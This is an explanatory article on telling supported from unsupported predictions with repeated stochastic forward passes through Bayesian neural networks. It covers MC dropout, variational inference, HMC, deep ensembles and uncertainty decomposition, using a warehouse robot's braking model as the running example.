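# Telling supported predictions from unsupported ones with repeated stochastic passes through a Bayesian neural network

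## What does it mean for a learned model to predict without support?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Running the network once on an input is called a forward pass. In an ordinary network each weight has a single value, so the same input always produces the same output. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over its weights. Each forward pass can use a different random draw of the weights, so repeated passes on one input produce a collection of predictions. Their mean is the forecast, and their standard deviation, or spread, estimates how much the forecast depends on data that nobody collected. The spread matters because ordinary networks give an equally definite answer whether or not their training data bears on the question.

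### An agent outside its data

A warehouse robot might plan its movements with a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Such a network is also called a world model. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes an early version by Schmidhuber, who extended a control system with a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. A planner can feed each predicted state back into the model to build an imagined trajectory, called a rollout, and compare several rollouts before the robot moves.

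Suppose the robot has only ever driven on level concrete, and the planner now needs its stopping distance on a wet ramp. The network runs as usual and returns 0.8 metres. It would also return a single distance for the concrete floor, where it was trained on ten thousand recorded stops, so the planner can't tell from the number alone whether training data supports it. The stops on concrete belong to the training distribution, the range of situations that produced the training examples and how often each occurs. The wet ramp is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike those in the training data. The 0.8 metres is an unsupported prediction, a definite forecast for an input on which the training data has little bearing.

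*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) illustrates this situation with a one-dimensional example, in which several quite different curves pass plausibly through a few observed transitions. If an engineer keeps only one of those curves, long rollouts often leave the range of the data, where the model's predictions are essentially arbitrary but still made "with full confidence". Deisenroth and colleagues thought model errors were the main reason why few people used learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Errors also carry forward along a rollout, since a wrong state at step five becomes the input at step six. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that local errors alter later predictions particularly once the imagined trajectory leaves the training data.

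### What "hallucinated" means

Researchers now often call unsupported predictions hallucinations, a word most people know from chatbots that state falsehoods. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) apply it to rollouts that stay visually fluent while drifting away from the true dynamics. For instance, given a maze layout absent from the training data, a world model might redraw the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from the training set. In the video game Pong, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

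Hansen and Wang argue that models hallucinate mostly where training data is sparse. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks and measured how faithfully it reproduced single images. It scored about 38 decibels (higher is better) on ten of the training tasks and about 17 on ten new ones, roughly a hundredfold difference in squared error. Further training on fifty recorded trajectories per task raised the score on the new tasks to about 36. They also devised three warning signals, each of which had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with the quality of rollouts on 9,000 held-out sequences. The improvement after further training is stronger evidence than these correlations, which could arise simply because some tasks are harder than others. The signals came from one network with fixed weights, not a BNN, and the signal most similar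 to a BNN's spread across passes measured how much the network's outputs varied under different random noise. The experiments therefore don't show how well a BNN would flag hallucinations.

*MEND* (2026), which presents a method for detecting and correcting hallucinations, uses a stricter definition. It counts a predicted next state as a hallucination if the environment's true dynamics do not permit it, given the current state and action. An agent that has passed through a wall is one example. Under this definition a hallucination is a wrong prediction, which is different from an unsupported one. The 0.8 metres for the wet ramp might happen to be correct, and a network too small to capture how the robot brakes could be wrong about the concrete floor despite its ten thousand examples. Repeated passes through a network do not compare its predictions with the real environment, so they can at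 best show missing support. For this method, the relevant sense of "hallucinated" is therefore "unsupported", and it applies to any kind of model, from a braking predictor to an image classifier.

### Why a high class probability is not evidence of support

A classifier attaches a probability to every answer, but that probability doesn't measure how well the network's training data covers the input. For example, a network that sorts images into three classes might return 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03. The lecture notes *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* point out that this list is still a single point estimate, as the 0.8 metres was.

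The probabilities come from a function called softmax, which exponentiates the raw score for each class and divides each result by their total so that the probabilities sum to 1. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. If class 1's score is higher by f, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A difference of 2 gives 0.88, 5 gives 0.993, and 20 gives about two billionths less than 1.

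*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) includes a sketch of how a classifier can behave far from its training data. It shows an idealised problem with one input and two classes, where all the training data lies between two vertical lines. A single fitted curve gives the score f. The data constrains the curve between the lines, but outside them the curve continues in whatever direction it was heading. At a point x* well to one side, the curve has climbed so high that softmax converts the score into a probability of 1 for class 1. There are no training examples near x*, and the probability is high only because the curve kept rising over the long distance from the data.

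The same drawing has a shaded band around the curve, showing the range of other curves the data would allow. The band is narrow between the lines and wide at x*. Suppose five curves from the band give leads of 20, 12, 5, −4 and −10 at x*. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 1, 1, 0.99, 0.02 and 0, which average 0.60. Someone who saw only the first curve would have taken class 1 as certain. Averaging corrects this overconfidence only if the curves differ at x*. If all five leads had been above 10, the average would have stayed at practically 1.

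### A fair coin and an untossed coin

An average of 0.60 is ambiguous, because a middling probability can come from two different situations. For a coin of unknown bias, one might treat every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting distribution is the prior. As tosses come in, Bayes' theorem moves probability toward the biases that make the observed results likely, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. Before the first toss, the forecast for heads is 50%, and the standard deviation of the possible biases is 0.29. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the forecast is still 50%, but the standard deviation has dropped to about 0.016.

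The thousand tosses removed epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. They left aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome itself and which more data of the same kind does not remove. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a similar example, in which the next coin flip is as random as ever after a thousand flips. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard reference on the distinction, observe that learning algorithms usually do not separate the two. The distinction matters for the robot. If its stopping distance on concrete varies because of small bumps, the planner should leave a margin and drive on. If the distance is uncertain because nobody has tried the ramp, one slow test run could remove most of the uncertainty.

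*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is unambiguous only within a chosen model. Someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict its fall better than chance, and what had counted as randomness would turn out to be ignorance. Likewise, the robot's stopping distance may look noisy only because its state leaves out how wet the floor is. With a moisture sensor, the model could learn to predict part of that variation from data.

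### Many networks fit the same data

Repeated passes rely on the fact that many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Where the data determines the function, networks with these weights must return nearly the same output to fit it. Elsewhere they may differ, so disagreement among them is a sign that the data does not determine the answer.

Suppose, for example, that the data are three points on a line, with y equal to 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. The formula y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) passes through all three for any value of c, because the added term is zero at each of them. If c ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, the formula gives values from 1.46 to 1.54 at x = 1.5, which lies between two data points, but from −1 to 11 at x = 5.

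Candidates can agree at a point even when no data supports the prediction there. If c could range only from −0.001 to 0.001, all the candidates' predictions at x = 5 would lie within 0.06 of 5, though the data would be no closer to x = 5 than before. They would agree because c was restricted before any data arrived. A large spread is therefore decent evidence that support is missing, but a small spread can mean either that the data constrains the answer or that all the sampled networks extrapolate in the same way.

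A BNN replaces c with the weights. An engineer chooses a prior over them, often a normal distribution centred on zero, and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

p(weights | data) = p(data | weights) × p(weights) / p(data)

The first term on the right is larger for weights that fit the examples better. The denominator is an average over every possible setting of the weights, so nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Practical methods instead draw weights from a simpler distribution, called the approximate posterior. Each run of the network with weights drawn this way is a stochastic forward pass.

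### From MacKay and Neal to dropout

In the thesis chapter *The Language of Uncertainty*, Gal traces Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) back to AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987. Denker and colleagues put a prior over a network's weights, then set the probability of every setting inconsistent with the training data to zero. This left only the networks that fit the data. Gal credits Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989) with the first model that would be called a BNN today.

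In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay turned this into a working method that put error bars on a network's weights and output. Following Denker and LeCun, he approximated the posterior by a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights. In a companion paper on classifiers, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), he averaged the class probabilities over the posterior. This averaging "moderates" the output of the single best network, which is the same repair that the softmax sketch illustrated more than twenty years later.

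Neal, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (1993), avoided assuming a normal shape for the posterior by running a simulation that moved through the space of weights and visited each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The test problem was a simulated robot arm, with two joint angles as inputs and the position of the hand as output. Neal trained a network with 16 hidden units on 200 noisy cases from two separate regions of the input space. Averaging the last 250 sampled networks gave a slightly lower test error than the best conventional training. Neal also plotted the individual outputs of fifty of these networks on a grid of inputs, and they were more widely scattered outside the two training regions. The plot illustrates the central idea directly, though it covers one small problem and was judged by eye. Each run took around four hours on a computer of the time.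 Neal's book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), which grew out of this work, addresses, among other questions, how people can safely use networks when training data is limited.

Computational demands shaped much of the later work. Hinton and van Camp had proposed in 1993 to fit an independent normal distribution to each weight, an approach now called mean-field variational inference. Graves made it workable for large networks in 2011, but according to Gal it still performed badly, perhaps because it ignores how weights depend on each other. Blundell and colleagues improved the results in 2015 with a method that doubles the number of parameters.

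Gal and Ghahramani then found a method that needs much less computation. Many engineers already trained their networks with dropout, which disables a random subset of units at each training step to prevent overfitting, and turned it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training can be interpreted as fitting an approximate posterior. If dropout is left on at prediction time, every pass is a draw from that distribution. They named this procedure Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, and it works with existing networks unchanged. They tried it on about 200 data points of carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, training on the earlier part of the record and extrapolating to later dates. For a date far beyond its data, a five-layer network with dropout off gave a senseless value with high confidence. Turning dropout on still produced a senseless mean forecast, but the individual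 passes scattered widely around it.

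## How do repeated passes sample different networks?

MC dropout is one of several ways to draw random weights for a pass. All of them aim at the same forecast, which is an average over every possible network. Write w for a complete set of weights, x for a new input and y for its outcome. The forecast is then

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

The first factor inside the integral is the prediction of the network with weights w. The second is the posterior, which sets how much each network counts. The integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights, often millions, and nobody can work it out exactly. But anyone who can draw weight sets w₁, …, w_T from the posterior can estimate it by running the network once with each set and averaging the results:

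p(y | x, data) ≈ (1/T) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_T)]

The T terms need no weighting, because networks with a high posterior probability already appear more often among the draws. If the passes sample an approximate posterior q(w), increasing T gives a more precise estimate of the average under q, but that average may be far from the one under the true posterior. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they obtain the network weights for each pass.

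### Choosing an approximate posterior

Variational inference searches a family of easy-to-sample distributions for the member q closest to the posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q || p), which is the average of log(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if q often produces weights that are very improbable under p.

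Measuring the distance to the posterior seems to require knowing the posterior. Substituting Bayes' theorem into the definition gets around this:

KL(q(w) || p(w | data)) = log p(data) − ELBO

ELBO = E_q[log p(data | w)] − KL(q(w) || p(w))

E_q means an average over weights drawn from q. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. Statisticians call p(data) the evidence, and the ELBO can never exceed log p(data) because a KL divergence is never negative. Nobody can compute log p(data), but it is the same for every q, so the q with the highest ELBO is also closest to the posterior.

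The first term of the ELBO is high if networks drawn from q fit the training examples. The second term subtracts a penalty for moving q away from the prior. Without this penalty, the best q would collapse onto the best-fitting set of weights, and every pass would give the same prediction. The penalty lets a weight that the data hardly constrains stay about as variable as under the prior.

### A mean and a width for every weight

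In mean-field variational inference, q gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced a practical way to fit these distributions, called Bayes by Backprop. For each weight, it stores a mean μ and a number ρ that sets the standard deviation through σ = log(1 + e^ρ), which is positive for any ρ.

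Networks learn by following derivatives, and it isn't obvious how to differentiate through a random draw. Blundell and colleagues draw a noise value ε from a standard normal distribution and then compute the weight from it:

w = μ + log(1 + e^ρ) × ε

All the randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on μ or ρ, so w is a differentiable function of both. For example, if μ is 0.8 and ρ is −2, the standard deviation is about 0.127. A draw of ε = 1.5 then gives a weight of 0.99, and ε = −0.4 gives 0.75.

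One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a fresh ε for every weight and compute the weights.
2. Run the network on the training examples and compute the cost, log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(data | w). On average over the draws, this is the ELBO with its sign reversed.
3. Find the derivative of the cost with respect to each weight by backpropagation, the algorithm that ordinary training uses.
4. Convert it into derivatives for μ and ρ. The one for μ uses the ordinary derivative as it stands, and the one for ρ multiplies it by ε/(1 + e^(−ρ)). Each also has a small extra term, because μ and ρ appear directly in log q(w).
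5. Move μ and ρ a little in the direction that lowers the cost.

At prediction time, each pass repeats only the first step and then runs the network on the new input. Storing two numbers per weight doubles the parameter count, but it lets the engineer draw as many different networks as needed.

Some practical choices are less principled than the derivation. Engineers usually train on small batches of examples, so they have to divide the penalty for moving away from the prior among the batches. Blundell and colleagues found that applying about half of it to the first batch, a quarter to the second, and so on worked well. This makes the prior dominate early in each run through the data and lets the examples dominate later. Adjusting the prior during training gave them worse results, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights and then kept the network near them.

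Treating the weights as independent is a more serious limitation. Suppose the data determines only the sum of two weights. The posterior is then a long diagonal ridge, along which one weight rises as the other falls. Two independent normals can't line up with a diagonal, so the fitted q covers only a short stretch of the ridge, and networks drawn from it differ too little. This is one reason such methods can be overconfident in gaps between data points.

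### Dropout as a way of drawing weights

In MC dropout the random networks come from masks. For layer i, let M_i be the matrix of trained weights, and let z_i be a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each unit that feeds into the layer. Each entry is 1 with probability p, the chance of keeping a unit, and 0 otherwise. (Some papers use p for the chance of dropping one.) The weights for one pass are

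W_i = M_i diag(z_i)

Here diag(z_i) is a matrix with the entries of z_i along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it zeroes the column of weights applied to a dropped unit's output.

Gal and Ghahramani show in their appendix how ordinary dropout training can amount to maximising an ELBO. They choose a q that draws the weights leaving each unit from a very narrow normal distribution, centred on the trained values with probability p and on zero with probability 1 − p.

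The first term can be estimated by drawing just one random set of weights for each training example and measuring how well the resulting network predicts that example. If the outcomes have normally distributed noise, this measure is the negative squared error, apart from constants. Dropout training already computes this error, since it runs each example through a randomly masked network.

The second term is the divergence from a normal prior centred on zero. For layers with many units, Gal and Ghahramani approximate it by p/2 times the sum of the squared trained weights, plus a constant. Many engineers already add a penalty on squared weights to the training loss, under the name weight decay. Putting the two terms together and rescaling gives the usual loss for a network with dropout:

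loss = (average error over N examples) + λ × (sum of squared weights), with λ = p l² / (2Nτ)

In the formula for λ, τ is the inverse of the variance of the outcome noise, and l is a length-scale. A larger l corresponds to a prior belief that the true function varies more slowly. An engineer who picked λ by trial and error has therefore also picked a combination of prior and noise level, perhaps without knowing it.

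If the narrow normals in this equivalence shrink to exact points, the KL divergence becomes infinite. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by giving them a tiny width, around 10⁻³³, which is effectively zero on a computer. The divergence then contains a large constant that doesn't affect training. The weights still vary from pass to pass, because each one is either its trained value m or zero. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) times the size of m, or 0.3 times if p is 0.9.

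Conventional prediction, with the masks off, multiplies the weights by p to compensate. MC dropout runs this loop instead:

```
input: trained matrices M_1 … M_L, keep probability p, new input x, passes T

for t = 1 to T:
    for each layer i = 1 to L:
        draw z_i, with each entry 1 with probability p, otherwise 0
        W_i = M_i · diag(z_i)
    y_t = output of the network on x with weights W_1 … W_L

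mean   = (y_1 + … + y_T) / T
spread = square root of the average of (y_t − mean)²
```

Suppose the last layer of the robot's braking model adds up contributions from four units, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 metres, and each unit is kept with probability p = 0.8. With masks off, the conventional forecast for the wet ramp is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 metres. With masks on, a pass that keeps every unit gives 1.0 metres, one that drops only the first gives 0.4, and one that drops only the fourth gives 1.4. If only this layer has dropout, the passes average 0.8 metres in the long run, so only their disagreement adds information to the conventional forecast. With dropout in several layers, the average of the passes usually differs somewhat from the conventional forecast.

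### Sampling without dropout or learned widths

Many networks have no dropout but do use batch normalisation, which rescales the input to each unit by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, these two numbers come from the small batch of examples the network is processing, so the output for one example depends on which others are in the batch. At prediction time, engineers normally replace them with fixed values from the whole training set. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018) instead keep the randomness by drawing a new batch from the training data for each pass and using its means and standard deviations to process the new input. The batch must be the same size as in training, or the passes would sample a different distribution from the one that training fitted.

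Like MC dropout, this method needs no retraining, but its Bayesian interpretation requires more assumptions. To reconcile the ELBO with ordinary weight decay, Teye and colleagues had to assume that the units within a layer are uncorrelated, that every layer uses batch normalisation, and that the dataset and batches are large. They also had to leave out the scale and shift that batch normalisation usually learns for each unit.

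Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) works without a simpler family of distributions. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. The algorithm gives the particle a random push and follows its path in many small steps, each of which needs a derivative computed over the entire training set. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the error of moving in steps. If the algorithm runs for long enough, the accepted points are samples from the true posterior. Neal's simulation for the robot arm was an early use of HMC.

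Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 specialised processors to run HMC on a modern image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Every sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring one run through the training data. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 samples in each and keeping the next 240, for a total of about 61 million runs through the data. They intended the result as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a practical method. The predictions of deep ensembles were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of mean-field variational inference were.

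The HMC reference is itself uncertain. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted class probabilities passed a common test of whether separate chains agree, although some individual weights differed greatly between chains. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that when the same samples were used to classify artificially corrupted images, accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some corruptions, clearly more than it varied within any one chain. HMC is therefore a more reliable reference for images like the training data than for unfamiliar ones, where a reference would be most useful for this task.

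A deep ensemble gets different networks by repeating the training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks, each starting from different random weights and seeing the examples in a different order. The forecast is the plain average of their predictions. Giving each network its own random resample of the data to add variety made the results worse, probably because each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. A deep ensemble makes no random draws at prediction time, so running it again on the same input returns the same five predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered it as a non-Bayesian alternative, but Izmailov and colleagues count it as an approximation to the Bayesian average because of its closeness to HMC.

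### What the samples cost

The methods put their costs in different places:

| Method | Training | Stored weights | One forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | One run, often slower to converge | Twice those of one network | T passes |
| MC dropout | One ordinary run with dropout | Same as one network | T passes |
| Batch normalisation | One ordinary run | Same as one network, plus access to training data | T passes, each with a training batch |
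| Deep ensemble | One run per member, typically five | One set per member | One pass per member |
| HMC | Tens of thousands of runs through the data per sample | One set per sample kept | One pass per sample kept |

For a network with ten million weights at four bytes each, MC dropout needs 40 megabytes, mean-field inference needs 80, and a five-member ensemble needs 200. Keeping 720 HMC samples, as Izmailov and colleagues did for CIFAR-10, would take nearly 29 gigabytes.

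Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes of MC dropout can run at the same time, so a forecast need not take longer than an ordinary one. This requires spare hardware, because total computation still grows in proportion to T, the number of passes. A planner that compares 200 rollouts of 30 steps makes 6,000 predictions before each move, which at 50 passes per prediction requires 300,000 passes. If prediction is the bottleneck, an ensemble of five networks can be the more efficient choice, even though it takes five times as much computation to train.

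### One draw for a whole sequence

The loop above draws the masks once per pass, but a recurrent network takes many steps in each pass. It reads one element of a sequence at each step, applies the same weights every time and carries a memory forward. The most common kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An engineer could draw a new mask at each step or use one mask for the whole sequence.

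Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the ELBO to derive how dropout masks should be sampled in a recurrent network. The prediction after the last step is computed from the previous memory, which is computed from the memory before that, and so on, with the same weights w each time. One sample from q therefore gives one w for the whole sequence. With dropout, this means using the same masks at every step for the inputs, the outputs and the connections that carry the memory. Earlier researchers had drawn new masks at each step and found that this damaged the memory, so many of them didn't use dropout on those connections.

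Suppose a memory unit survives each step with probability 0.9. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, if each step uses a new mask, but 0.9 for a sequence of any length if the mask is fixed. The 2019 *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* also attributes the poor results of per-step dropout to noise that keeps the network from retaining long-term memory.

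Drawing a new network at every step would also distort the spread of predicted positions. Suppose the robot's position after 100 steps is the sum of 100 predicted movements, and the predictions of networks drawn from q have a standard deviation of about 1 centimetre per step. If each step uses a new network, the differences are independent and partly cancel, so the final positions have a standard deviation of about 10 centimetres. If one network predicts the whole trajectory and is off by the same amount at each step, the standard deviation is about 100 centimetres. Not knowing how slippery a ramp is produces errors that repeat in this way, so using a new network at every step would greatly understate the model's uncertainty.

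Two recent engineering papers follow the rule. *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs* (Sapkota, Li and Li, 2026) trains LSTMs to replace slow simulations of how buildings move in earthquakes and wind. It uses a single draw of the weights for all time steps, because repeated dropout would leave very weak signals. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Atila and Spence, 2026) models a 37-storey steel frame and a simpler 40-storey building. It compresses 60-second simulations of 12,000 time steps into shorter sequences before the LSTM processes them. It makes 50 passes, each with one set of masks held fixed over time.

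Atila and Spence mask only the signals passing from one layer to the next, not the memory connections within a layer. This samples a narrower range of networks than the original proposal, which masks both. When they convert their estimates back into building movements, they add noise to the forecast to represent its total uncertainty. They use the same noise value at every time step because separate values would add artificial zigzags to the trajectories.

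### Is MC dropout Bayesian?

MC dropout is the most widely used of these methods for sampling a single network, and the one whose status as a Bayesian method is most in doubt. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is "essentially non-Bayesian". Their first objection is that the masks leave each weight either at its trained value or at zero. The masks can therefore generate only a finite number of networks, and the correct one will almost never be among them.

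They tested this on a problem small enough to have an exact answer. The true curve was a sum of ten fixed bumps, with random heights that the model had to learn from noisy observations. MC dropout switches each height on or off, which gives 1,024 possible curves, and none matched the true one. The exact posterior is a single normal distribution, but MC dropout replaced it with 1,024 separate points, whose positions all follow from one fitted set of heights and the zeros in the masks. On a KL measure of the mismatch with the exact posterior, where 0 is perfect, a normal distribution that allowed dependence between the heights scored 0.8, mean-field inference scored 3.2, and MC dropout scored infinity.

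A method with an infinite score can still predict well. Any finite set of networks gets that score, including the five members of a deep ensemble, yet Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles predict more like HMC than mean-field inference does. A forecast needs the sampled networks to give a suitable range of outputs, which they can do without including the exact true weights. Every variational method also restricts q in some way, so a poor fit to the posterior does not by itself put MC dropout outside the Bayesian framework.

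A second objection from Le Folgoc and colleagues is harder to answer. An engineer typically sets p by hand, often to whatever value gives the best accuracy. At p = 1 every pass is identical, and lower values generally make the passes vary more. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading MC dropout as a change to the model itself, in which each weight gets an on-off switch with a fixed prior probability. The method samples the switches from that prior and never updates them with data. Five years earlier, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had similarly argued that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data. With an untuned dropout rate, they found it more natural to see the passes as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

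The coin example shows that the spread from dropout can stay the same as data accumulates. Take a model with one weight m, which predicts heads with probability z × m, where z is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Training it by squared error without weight decay sets m to the observed share of heads. If half the tosses are heads, nine passes in ten give 0.5 and the rest give 0, so the standard deviation is 0.15 after either ten tosses or a thousand. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.14 after ten tosses, so the dropout figure happens to be about right. After a thousand, the posterior's standard deviation has fallen to 0.016, and the dropout figure is more than nine times too large.

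The squared error averaged over masks equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions across masks, so training discourages this variance at the training inputs. Larger networks have more room to reduce it because they can spread the computation across many units. The trained weights therefore carry information about where the data lies, even if the masks do not. Atila and Spence also let training adjust the dropout rate p along with the weights, which partly removes the objection that p is arbitrary.

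Other choices further weaken the Bayesian interpretation. Sapkota and colleagues set the noise variance to zero because their simulated data has no noise. This removes the weight-decay term from the loss, which was the only part of the formula through which the normal prior influenced the trained weights. They rely on dropout itself to prevent overfitting. The procedure is reasonable engineering, but it retains little of the prior used in the derivation.

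Gal and Ghahramani's derivation therefore justifies treating the passes as samples from a very restricted approximate posterior. It does not guarantee that their spread is the right size, because the spread depends partly on a dropout rate that may be unrelated to the data. Comparing the spread on the wet ramp with the spread on concrete, using the same network and dropout rate, is safer than treating either spread as an error bar in metres.

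## What do the mean and standard deviation across passes measure?

Let y₁, …, y_T be the predictions from T stochastic forward passes on one input. Their mean m and spread s are

m = (y₁ + … + y_T) / T

s² = [(y₁ − m)² + … + (y_T − m)²] / (T − 1)

The MC dropout loop in the previous section divided by T to compute the variance. This gives a slight underestimate, because a handful of passes always lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of all possible passes. Dividing by T − 1 corrects it. The difference is negligible at 50 passes but noticeable at five.

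Suppose a braking model for a faster robot makes five passes on each of two inputs, with these results in metres:

| Input | Five passes | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.01, 1.98, 2.03, 1.99, 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.019 |
| B | 2.6, 0.9, 3.1, 1.4, 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.886 |

A planner that used only the means would treat the two inputs alike, even though the sampled networks' predictions for B differ by up to 2.2 metres.

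The mean is the best single forecast if the penalty for an error grows with its square. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) restates the result from decision theory that the mean minimises the squared error the model itself expects, and that the variance is the error that remains. Other penalties call for other summaries. If a shelf stands 2.5 metres ahead, the planner should take into account that two of the five passes on B end in a collision. The mean may also be a value that hardly any network predicts. Gal and Ghahramani expect the distribution of forecasts from MC dropout to have many separate peaks, and they warn that the mean and variance give only a limited picture of that distribution.

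### Adding the noise in the outcome

The spread describes disagreement between networks about the average stopping distance. Real stops also vary around their average. Suppose the network with weights w predicts an outcome with mean μ(w) and noise variance σ²(w). The law of total variance then gives

Var(y) = E_w[σ²(w)] + Var_w[μ(w)]

For fixed weights w, the average of y² is σ²(w) + μ(w)². Averaging this over w and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the variance of y, which is E_w[σ²(w)] plus the variance of the predicted means, E_w[μ(w)²] − (E_w[μ(w)])².

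The average noise variance is the aleatoric part. The variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part, and s² is an estimate of it. If stops on both inputs have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the totals are

A: 0.01 + 0.00037 = 0.01037, a standard deviation of 0.102

B: 0.01 + 0.785 = 0.795, a standard deviation of 0.892

Noise makes up 96% of the variance for A and just over 1% for B. A planner should use the total standard deviation to choose a safety margin, which for A is about five times the spread across passes. It should use the spread alone to judge whether training data supports the forecast, because the total would also be large for a well-studied but bumpy floor.

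Gal and Ghahramani calculate the total variance as the sample variance of the passes plus 1/τ, where τ is the inverse noise variance from their derivation. The 1/τ term is the aleatoric part, and τ would be 100 in this example. They use the same τ for every input, so the formula can't represent a floor that is bumpy in some places and smooth in others. They get τ by rearranging the earlier formula for the weight decay λ, so changing λ changes the reported noise. With 10,000 training examples, p = 0.9 and l = 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.15 when λ is 10⁻⁶ and 0.47 when λ is 10⁻⁵.

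A more flexible design gives the network a second output for the noise variance, so each pass returns a mean and a variance. The aleatoric part is the average of these variances. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives this version of the formula for deep ensembles. But the network learns to predict the noise variance too, so on an unfamiliar input that prediction is as much an extrapolation as the mean.

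### Random outcomes are not random networks

The five numbers for input B could also be outcomes drawn from the forecast of a single network with fixed weights. If that network had learned from ten thousand stops on loose gravel and predicted a mean of 2.0 metres with a noise standard deviation of 0.9, five random draws might well be 2.6, 0.9, 3.1, 1.4 and 2.0. Their standard deviation would still be 0.886, but it would reflect variation in the gravel rather than a lack of data. Nobody can tell from the five numbers alone which case produced them.

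A single set of weights gives only one μ(w), so the epistemic term is zero no matter how many outcomes someone draws. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes this about its baseline, which uses a single set of weights.

Some models also take random noise as an input. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, add a latent variable z, a random number that stands for conditions the data does not record, such as how wet the floor is. Here the weights carry the epistemic uncertainty and z carries aleatoric uncertainty. Separating them takes nested sampling:

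1. Draw a set of weights.
2. Keep those weights fixed, draw many values of z, and record the mean and variance of the resulting predictions.
3. Repeat with new weights.
4. Average the recorded variances for the aleatoric part, and take the variance of the recorded means for the epistemic part.

If each set of weights gets only one draw of z, the spread of the results combines variation from the weights with variation from z. Averaging 100 draws of z for each set of weights reduces noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 metres to about 0.09 metres in each recorded mean.

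Depeweg and colleagues applied an entropy version of this procedure to a curve with varying noise. They drew 750 training inputs from clusters around −4, 0 and 4. The noise was largest at 0, where there was plenty of data, so total uncertainty would not have reliably shown where data was missing. Their epistemic estimate was high between clusters and low inside them. The example has one input dimension and a small network, and they caution that in more complicated problems the most informative points may not be where data is scarce.

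In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) estimate a world model's uncertainty from noise alone. They consider robots that cannot see everything relevant to their task, such as one looking for a fridge outside its field of view. Their predictor turns random noise into a possible future, in a compressed representation of the scene. For each candidate plan, they draw N noise vectors, run them all through the same trained predictor, and call the results an ensemble. They measure uncertainty as the variance of these results, averaged over the dimensions of the representation. The planner favours plans with high variance because those are more likely to reveal a hidden goal. The system succeeded up to 22% more often than LeWorldModel, an earlier model that predicts a single future.

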